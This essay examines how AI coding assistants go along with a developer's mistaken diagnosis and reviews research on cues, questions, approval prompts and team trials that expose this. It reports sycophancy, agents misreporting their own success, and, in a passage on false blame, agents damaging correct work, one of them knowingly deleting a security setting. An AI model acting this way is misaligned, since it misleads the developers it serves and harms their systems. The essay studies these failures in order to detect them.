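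Organisations have long appointed devil's advocates, people who argue against the prevailing view. According to research that Han and Martelaro summarise, this can improve decisions, but people who argue points they don't believe tend to raise superficial, unconvincing objections, and colleagues may dislike them for it. With an AI in the role, nobody has to risk being disliked. Han and Martelaro also cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions.

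An appointed critic still differs from a sincere one. A colleague who doubts the race has some reason to doubt it, perhaps a memory of the cache, so her objection is itself evidence. An assistant told to object to everything would object to all 40 of the invented proposals, and the chance of a flaw after each objection would still be 25%. When the assistant in that example objected of its own accord, the chance rose to 50%. A sincere critic also tends to persist until somebody answers her, while an assistant that gives in easily may drop a good objection at the first complaint.

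Disagreement that an assistant produces on instruction is therefore only as useful as its content. "Have you ruled out a cached copy of the price?" is a good question because the developer can check the answer in a minute. "Locks can slow the system down" is less useful because it applies to nearly every lock.

Field data show that developers reject some unsolicited objections even when they are valid. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examines replies to CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. Of the reasons developers gave for rejecting its comments, 42% were that a valid suggestion didn't fit how they wanted to write the code (23.7% deliberate trade-offs and 18.3% preferences). The combined share grew over time, even as the tool improved technically. In one case the developer reminded CodeRabbit that it had raised the same point before. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which looks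 at replies to several kinds of agent comment, counts 112 discussions in which developers defended an intentional decision and 67 in which the suggestion was incorrect. One agent warned that a change had removed setup steps that had never existed.

Developers may reject objections that are valid. The checkout developer would dismiss a comment that the lock looked unnecessary by explaining that she had added it on purpose, and researchers would probably record the decision as intentional. To tell good rejections from bad ones, they would have to check later whether the decision had worked. But if most objections a developer sees concern choices she made knowingly, she will soon skim them all, including the one about her diagnosis. Models that correct too much would make this worse.

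### Asking before editing

An assistant can interrupt a mistake by asking a question, without taking a position. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, that improved results on coding tasks simply by prompting a model to ask questions when it was uncertain. But if a developer asks for a lock to fix a suspected race condition, the assistant may be uncertain only about which kind of lock to use, and ask about that without questioning whether the race condition exists.

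Most tests of clarifying questions use simulated users. In *ClarEval* (2026), a program compares the agent's question with a list of trigger phrases and returns a prepared answer. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), one AI plays a client with the complete requirements, and another checks each reply for accuracy before the coding agent receives it. These benchmarks measure whether agents ask for missing information, but their simulated users always know the correct answer. A developer who wrongly believes that two updates are colliding would say yes if the assistant asked whether they were.

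Asking a developer what she has seen is safer than asking what she believes. If asked "How long does the old price stay on the page?", she would answer "hours", which doesn't fit a race condition. An assistant that can read the code should probably check where the page gets its price before asking anything.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 software tasks with missing information and found that agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. The users were also simulated in this study, so the burden on real developers could be lighter or heavier. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), 15 developers completed a five-day trial of an assistant that made unprompted suggestions. They found it easy to use, but differed widely over how active it should be and how much control they wanted. A setting for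 this would please more people, but it would also let developers silence the assistant when they were most sure of themselves.

### Making people think before they accept

Cues that show doubt or disagreement fail if nobody reads them. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) summarise an argument that people start to reflect when something puzzles them, and that polished, agreeable output gives them nothing to puzzle over. Cognitive forcing prompts reflection with an interface step that makes people think, or commit to a judgement, before they can accept an AI's answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 people, in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance where explanations had not, but did not eliminate it.

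Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans, the lists of steps that many AI tools now produce before starting work. They recruited 214 people online for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Each person saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it, rated how ready both were to use, went through the forcing step, then rated both again and gave written feedback. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each person worked under one of four conditions.

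- With no forcing, people clicked a button to proceed.
- The assumptions version asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of the plan. People chose an answer from a list or wrote their own.
- The what-if version asked people to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The combined version asked the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

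Ghosh and colleagues defined overreliance as accepting a plan or draft that contained a planted error. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, a statistically significant difference. Neither version differed significantly from no forcing. They conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but this comparison does not establish that it worked better than a plain button.

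A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In this analysis, people who answered the assumptions question had less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with people who had no forcing (an odds ratio of 0.45). However, the adjusted results reverse the order of all four conditions, and they show people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted results show them doing worse. This pattern would appear if the analysis had swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers. In that case, the assumptions question would have roughly halved the odds of inaccurate feedback, and the support for the paper's conclusion would be stronger than its simple comparisons suggest. Until somebody checks the data, the experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that forcing helps.

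The questions did not significantly change people's reported overall mental load. People found the assumptions question less demanding than the combined version, yet rated the combined version more helpful, even though it did not significantly reduce overreliance. According to the abstract, people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but that difference was not significant, and six of 12 people in separate interviews preferred the assumptions question. One interviewee wanted no questions at all so that he could concentrate on the task. A company that chose a design by its users' ratings could therefore pick a less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues note that people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment also tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

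### Plan screens and approval prompts

Coding agents often show plans as well. For the checkout page, the plan might be to find the code that updates prices, add a lock, and test it with two updates at once. If the developer were asked what adding a lock assumes, she could answer that two updates are colliding, and might then realise that she had never seen this happen. Ghosh and colleagues expect such questions to help programmers notice early that an AI has misunderstood the task, though they tested them only on writing tasks.

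The benefit is less certain for sycophancy, for two reasons. First, the planted errors were the AI's own, and a careful reader could find them by comparing the plan with the task. That comparison wouldn't reveal the error in the checkout plan, which follows a mistaken request exactly. Second, an AI wrote the possible answers to the assumptions question. If the assistant that accepted the developer's theory of a race also writes the list, it may offer assumptions about how the lock works and omit the assumption that the race exists. A question such as "What have you seen that shows two updates colliding?" would avoid both problems, because the developer can't answer it by restating her theory. It seems nobody has yet tested such a question with programmers.

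An approval prompt does less to force thought, because a developer can sensibly allow an edit without considering whether the diagnosis behind it is right. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about these prompts. They recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Without that distinction, if the developer refuses an edit because she has begun to doubt the race condition diagnosis, the agent may simply put the lock in another file.

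Frequent prompts also wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told them too little, for example by showing a short command that ran a script but not what the script did. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped its task. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

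Tools can reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, cut prompts by 84%. Other tools ask developers to approve the plan instead of each step. Both changes could leave developers with more attention for the remaining decisions. But a sandbox doesn't protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the resulting fix may be harmless to the computer. Plan approval gives the developer only one chance to catch the error before the agent builds on it.

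Questions that force people to think could lose their effect in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and argues for asking such questions only where overreliance occurs. Suppose the invented assistant asked for evidence at each of its 36 approvals, each answer took a minute, and this led the developer to catch four more of the eight wrong ones. She would spend nine minutes per error caught, a small burden compared with a wrong fix in a live shop. But 28 of the 36 questions would concern sound proposals, and by the tenth she might be typing "yes" without thinking. It would be better to ask only when a request names a cause that nothing in the conversation or the code supports. The assistant would then have to recognise such requests, however, and sycophantic models often fail to question them.

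| Cue | Agreement it could expose | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights on improbable tokens | Little; mostly slips in code | No benefit for 30 programmers (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Distraction |
| Highlights on likely edits | False confirmation, if the error is in the code | Same study: faster than with improbable tokens, no clear gain in accuracy | Needs data on repairs; may invite overreliance |
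| Stated confidence | False confirmation | Agents overestimated their success (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*) | False reassurance |
| Alternatives in the code | Unwarranted agreement with a design choice | 31% fewer vulnerabilities; 18 people, two of them professionals (Anaya González and colleagues) | About 40 seconds more per suggestion |
| Case against a proposal | Unwarranted agreement, over-compliance | More edits by 45 design students (Han and Martelaro) | Unwanted objections, discouragement |
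| Question before editing | Unwarranted agreement, if it asks for observations | Mostly simulated users, as in *Asking What Matters* | Interruptions |
| Question about a plan's assumptions | Unwarranted agreement with a diagnosis | 214 people on writing tasks; benefit over no question uncertain (Ghosh and colleagues) | Effort; empty answers if overused |
| Approval prompt | Over-compliance, if it shows the edit | Interviews and a survey of practitioners (Salerno and colleagues) | Fatigue, automatic approval |

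## Testing an assistant's agreement and a team's ability to detect it

A developer can test her own diagnosis in an ordinary chat window with a four-step procedure, shown here for the checkout page.

1. Ask neutrally before stating a view: "The checkout page sometimes shows yesterday's price for hours. What could cause this? Don't edit anything yet."
2. Put the opposite proposal in a fresh session. One session gets "I think two threads are racing to update the price", and another gets "I think the page is reading an old saved copy of the price".
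3. Ask for an observation that would refute the diagnosis: "What would I see if this were not a race?"
4. Run that check.

No experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure with developers. The evidence covers individual steps, and most of it comes from models answering scripted prompts. The fourth step matters most because it is the only one whose result doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion.

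### Asking before stating a view

For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions and reworded each as statements, such as "I believe that..." or "I am convinced that...". Three models answered them all, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy. Answers to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to the statements scored about 24 percentage points higher. The more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was.

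Dubois and colleagues then tried turning statements back into questions. This worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another answered the question, and less well when a single model did both in the same session, where the original statement was still visible. So the developer is probably better off keeping her theory out of the session than rephrasing it afterwards. But the questions were about hobbies, relationships and health and had no clear answers, so the study can't show that neutral wording makes answers more accurate.

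When models looked for *code smells*, which are signs of poor design, leading prompts also changed their verdicts on identical code in up to 72% of cases, according to *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026).

Coding agents can investigate before they answer, but a wrong hint can still lower their success rate. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in...", to benchmark tasks with known solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, the hints cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT-5.5's from 80.5% to 64.0%. On a harder set, however, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with the wrong hints than without them.

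*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 538 short, faulty Python programs, once with a correct diagnosis and once with a confident but wrong one. The table shows the share of programs each model fixed.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
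| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

All five models did better with a correct diagnosis than with none. A developer who withholds a correct theory therefore loses this benefit, which is a reason to state the theory later rather than not at all.

When Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether each wrong diagnosis identified the real cause, the models mostly said no, even though they had followed the same diagnoses when asked for a fix. This is a good argument for asking a model to judge a diagnosis before asking it for code. But the researchers asked this only about wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have seemed just as good at spotting errors. They also allowed the models little or no reasoning, and current agents usually get more.

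A developer who asks a question instead of stating her theory may still not get an independent diagnosis. "Could this be a race condition?" names only one cause, and an agent may also find her theory in the ticket's title. If the reply lists five possible causes with a race condition first, she may stop reading there.

### Proposing the opposite in a fresh session

If an assistant agrees that a race condition caused a bug, the developer can't tell whether it would have agreed with any other explanation. Dual-stance evaluation tests for this by presenting each side of a question separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this for 25 topics with a small model, Llama-3-8B. Each prompt asked the model to talk like a friend, gave an opinion and asked whether the model agreed.

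On seven topics, including whether cats or dogs are better, the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. It also agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. Testing only the claim that books are better would have made this preference look like sycophancy.

The friendly setting caused much of the agreement. Agreement on the seven topics fell to 5% with a neutral prompt and to 2% with a request for an expert's honest assessment. But under both of these prompts the model endorsed neither side, which is not much help to someone who has to choose. On well-known facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it rejected the false side almost every time, even in the friendly setting. The cause of a bug is also a fact, but the model hasn't learned it in advance, so it's hard to know which pattern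 to expect.

For the checkout page, the alternative to "it's a race" should be a rival cause, since "it's not a race" gives the assistant nothing to investigate. Suppose the assistant from the invented example, which endorsed 93% of sound proposals and 80% of flawed ones, is given two diagnoses in separate sessions, and one of them is right. If its answers are independent, it will endorse both about 75% of the time, which shows the developer that its agreement is worthless for this bug. It will endorse only the right diagnosis 19% of the time and only the wrong one 5%. When it endorses just one, it is therefore right in about 78% of cases, which is better than guessing between the two but not reliable enough to close a ticket.

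The sessions need to be separate because earlier messages can influence later answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares answers given with and without a user's conversation history, and *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents' multi-step way of working increases harmful agreement. If the first session has already added the lock, the second should start from a copy of the code made before that change. Otherwise, even in a new chat window, the second agent will find the lock in the code, perhaps with a comment about the race.

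The two messages should also be equally long and equally confident. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found Llama 4 Maverick sycophantic on 34.2% of topics when the user asked directly, but on 94.7% when the user argued a case. If a developer writes three sentences for the race and one for the cache, the assistant's answers may differ only because she argued harder for the race. The test also doesn't help if both diagnoses are wrong, for example because the real cause was a late nightly price import.

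### Asking what would refute the diagnosis

An observation is evidence against a race condition only if a race condition would make it unlikely. Both theories can explain why the page sometimes shows the wrong price, so the useful observations are those for which the theories make different predictions.

| Look here while the old price is showing | If two updates collided | If the page reads a saved copy |
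|---|---|---|
| Price in the database | Yesterday's | Today's |
| Page after clearing the cache | Still yesterday's | Today's |

This step has the least evidence. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) describes agents that propose a cause for a bug and then trace the code to see whether the evidence supports it. In its example, a bug report mentions a race condition, so the developer inspects the threading code. That is sensible if the report is right, but an agent that follows a report containing the developer's mistake would begin in the wrong place.

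*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (2025) comes closer. It gives a model faulty code, a failed test and a student's misconception, and asks for a chain of deductions from the test result to a statement that contradicts the misconception. The checkout developer needs such a chain, but the paper's prompt labels the student's belief as a misconception, and nobody has labelled hers as one.

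An assistant asked for a refutation will nearly always give one, and its explanation may be wrong even when its objection is right. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), when the older model GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty programs on one benchmark, it described the symptom accurately in 98.2% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 59.1%. So the developer should ask for evidence she can inspect and give little weight to any new explanation that comes with it.

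### Running the check

The next time the page shows the old price, the developer checks the database and finds today's price. The update went through, so a race between updates can't be the cause. She clears the cache, and the page shows the correct price. If the database had held yesterday's price, she could have ruled out the cache, but she would still have had to choose between a race and a late import.

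The developer should read the result herself. Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that models had made worse by following a wrong diagnosis. They then gave the models a new wrong diagnosis in each of five rounds, along with a failing test. Despite the evidence from the test, the models were no more likely to stop following the wrong diagnosis in the last round than in the first.

Jaiswal and colleagues then stopped giving the wrong instructions and let the models repair the damaged programs on their own. Most were still broken after five attempts, and the researchers call this irrecoverable. That seems too strong, because the models had already failed repeatedly on these programs, and a developer can restore the earlier version. But the failed repairs are a good reason to restore it. Once the check has ruled out the race, she should remove the lock and start a new session with what she saw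 in the database, instead of asking the old session to try again.

Timing is the main weakness of this step. If she looks after the page has corrected itself, the database and the page will match and she will learn nothing. If she asks an agent to do the check, she needs to see the price it read, not just a report that the check passed.

### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

A much quicker test is to ask the assistant whether it is sure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models changed their answers in 46% of cases when asked this, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question gave the models no evidence for changing their answers.

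An assistant that changes its answer when challenged may be correcting a mistake rather than capitulating, though. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Qwen3-4B, answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly at first. When it had room for a long reply, it abandoned about 90 correct answers after the challenge and corrected about 147 wrong ones. A developer who sees her assistant change its answer can't tell whether it has abandoned a correct answer or corrected a wrong one.

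Qwen3-4B corrected itself much more often when it had room for a longer reply. When it had at most 96 tokens, it repaired only 12% of its wrong answers, compared with 43% when it had 1,024. It didn't become firmer about its correct answers, and abandoned more of them (14% against 8%).

Lee also looked inside the models. When replies were short, an internal signal that separated the wrong answers a model kept from those it corrected also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. When replies were long, the signal didn't improve that prediction beyond what the model's own confidence provided. Capitulation and self-correction therefore look like separate behaviours when a model can finish reasoning. When it can't, they look like one general tendency to switch answers, so asking "are you sure?" is least useful when an assistant must answer in one line.

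Whether the question helps on average depends on three rates. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The challenge then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). At Qwen3-4B's long-reply rates, the limit is about 76%. An assistant that is right 75% of the time would gain almost nothing from the question, and one that is right 90% of the time would lose about eight percentage points. The rates depend on the task, however. On an easier set of questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and the challenge helped although 86% of its first answers were right. Nobody should apply these figures to a current coding assistant, but the formula shows why a better assistant has more to lose.

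An apology is even less informative than a changed answer. Another of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers.

When a developer asks "Are you sure?", adding a suggestion such as "I think it's the cache" makes the question a worse check on the assistant's answer. In tests on three small models, Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. The developer would therefore mostly be measuring how readily the assistant follows her.

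Challenging an agent that can edit files can also do damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let 14 models finish or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, an agent recognised that deleting a website's security certificate setting would disable secure connections, and deleted it anyway. The agents had no access to the facts that would have settled these accusations, which could be something like the contents of a live shop's cache. Before questioning finished work, a developer should take away the agent's permission to edit.

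### Do standing instructions help?

Most assistants accept standing instructions that apply to every conversation, such as "Don't just agree with me". These can work very well in everyday conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight current models over five messages each, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight. The effect was weaker in the three sets of small or older models in the table below, including those in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026).

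| Instruction | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophantic conversations fell from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Colder replies, especially from Gemini |
| Avoid sycophancy (Dubois and colleagues) | A reduction, but smaller than from rephrasing the statement as a question | Not reported |
| Avoid sycophancy (*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*) | Up to 6.5 points fewer correct answers turned into the user's error | Some correct answers became uncertain |
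| Don't change an answer without a reason (Lee) | None measurable; Qwen3-4B abandoned 7.3% of right answers instead of 7.9% | None measurable |

An engineer fixing a broken checkout page may not much mind a cold assistant. But Pulipaka and colleagues warn that their test doesn't cover agents that use tools. *XYEval* does test such agents, and an instruction to watch for misleading suggestions only partly prevented the damage there. So the large effects in conversation are weak evidence that the effects would be as large in a coding agent.

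Instructions against deferring to the user can also make a model too resistant to correction. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave models such instructions, the models also adopted fewer answers, including correct ones, from sources described as reliable. The two reductions were strongly correlated (0.87 for frontier models). In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, however, models always revised their position when the user supplied good evidence. The results may differ because the simulated users in those tests supplied facts, such as a message in which a colleague admitted something, while the reliable sources in the other study mostly just asserted an answer.

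This suggests asking the agent for evidence instead of disagreement. An agent can follow the instruction "Before editing, list what in the code or logs supports my diagnosis" even when the developer is right. Mao and colleagues report that a simple rule about evidence reduced false admissions of fault. This is encouraging, though they tested accusations rather than diagnoses.

A team can measure the effect on its own assistant using the method of *XYEval*. The team takes 20 closed tickets with known causes, writes one plausible wrong cause for each, and presents the right and wrong causes in separate sessions, with and without the instruction. Everything else in the prompts should stay the same, since Gupta and colleagues found that moving a formatting instruction from the challenge to the question raised capitulation by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 8 in another. Twenty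 tickets give only a rough estimate. If the assistant endorsed 12 of the 20 wrong causes, the 95% margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

### A trial for the team

A team can plant errors to test separately how often its engineers notice when the assistant endorses a wrong cause. A colleague who won't take part picks ten old tickets and writes a sound and a flawed proposal for each. Twenty engineers then judge ten proposals each, five sound and five flawed, in random order and without knowing which are which. For each ticket, half the engineers see the flawed proposal and half see the sound one, so an unusually hard ticket can't distort the comparison.

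The assistant endorses every proposal, like the validating chatbot in the *Invisible Saboteurs* debugging experiment with students. That chatbot's prompt mentioned that the code contained intentional errors, and a model with this information might reveal the flaws through its wording. Writing the endorsements in advance and asking an outsider to guess from their wording alone which proposals are flawed is safer. If the guesses beat chance, the endorsements need rewriting.

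Engineers may read the code and run whatever they like in a copy that can't reach customers. They then accept or challenge each proposal and give a reason, because an engineer might reject the lock for its name without ever suspecting the cache.

Suppose the engineers challenge 45 of the 100 wrong endorsements and 15 of the 100 correct ones, so that the hit rate is 45% and the false-alarm rate 15%. A standard way to combine them is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

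d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at 0 and 84% at about 1. Here d′ is −0.13 − (−1.04), or about 0.91. The measure assumes that every endorsement arouses some suspicion, and that the engineer challenges an endorsement when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong endorsements arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, and d′ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0 means she can't tell wrong endorsements from correct ones. At 0.91, a randomly chosen wrong endorsement would seem more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one about 74% of the time.

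The 95% margin on the hit rate is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100),

or about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the 100 answers are independent, but a careful engineer is likely to be careful every time. If answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, and the margin becomes about 11.5 points. The margin on d′ is about 0.4 even without this correction. A trial of this size can show whether a team detects anything at all, but it would probably miss the effect of a training course that raised the hit rate from 45% to 55%.

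The test can't rank individual engineers. An engineer with a 45% chance of catching each flaw would catch at most one of her five about a quarter of the time. Managers should keep the results out of performance reviews, partly for this reason and partly because engineers who expect a grade will behave differently.

The trial involves some deception, so the engineers should agree beforehand to a study of how they work with the assistant, and learn the rest in a debrief. The organisers should explain every planted flaw, so that nobody goes back to work believing, for example, that a lock fixes a stale cache. They should also ask what led each person to accept or challenge each flaw, ask who had guessed the purpose, and offer to delete anyone's answers. Ten endorsements in a row would make many people suspicious, so it's worth comparing the first five answers with the last five.

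The trial can't easily reproduce how engineers judge their own proposals. They judge somebody else's in the trial, and they may find it harder to doubt a diagnosis of their own. A ticket written to suggest the wrong cause could lead them to propose it themselves, but the experimenters would then have less control over what they propose.

### Why a trial can flatter the team

In the trial, 45 of the 60 challenges are right, or 75%. Ordinary work may contain far fewer flawed proposals. If 5% were flawed and the engineers challenged wrong and correct endorsements at the same rates as in the trial, 1,000 endorsements would include 50 wrong ones. The engineers would challenge about 23 of those and about 143 of the 950 correct ones, so only 14% of their challenges would be right.

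The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, because people whose challenges are usually mistaken learn to challenge less. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Much of the effect seems to come from people becoming readier to answer "nothing there" rather than worse at seeing the target. Reading an endorsement differs from scanning an image, so the effect may be larger or smaller, but the incentive is similar.

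A higher threshold can even be the sensible response. Suppose missing a flaw does ten times as much harm as a needless challenge, and an engineer with a d′ of 0.91 sets her threshold to minimize the total harm. If 5% of proposals are flawed, she should challenge about 40% of the flawed ones and 12% of the sound ones. If half are flawed, as in the trial, she should challenge nearly all proposals, flawed or sound. Real engineers won't calculate this, but a trial with so many flawed proposals still pushes them to challenge more than they would at work.

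A warning has much the same effect. If the organisers announce that some endorsements are wrong, the hit rate might rise from 45% to 70% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 35%, but d′ would still be 0.91. The engineers would be more suspicious but no better at telling wrong endorsements from correct ones, and a team that reported only the hit rate would think they had improved. A warning could also improve detection, and so raise d′, if it led the engineers to run more checks.

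Making flaws as rare in the trial as they are at work requires many judgements. If 5% of proposals are flawed, the team would need 2,000 judgements to include 100 flawed proposals, or 100 judgements from each of the 20 engineers. If 20% are flawed, it would need 500, or 25 each, which the team could spread over several weeks of ordinary reviews. If the hit rate is lower in the 20% trial than in one where half the proposals are flawed, it is probably lower still in daily work.
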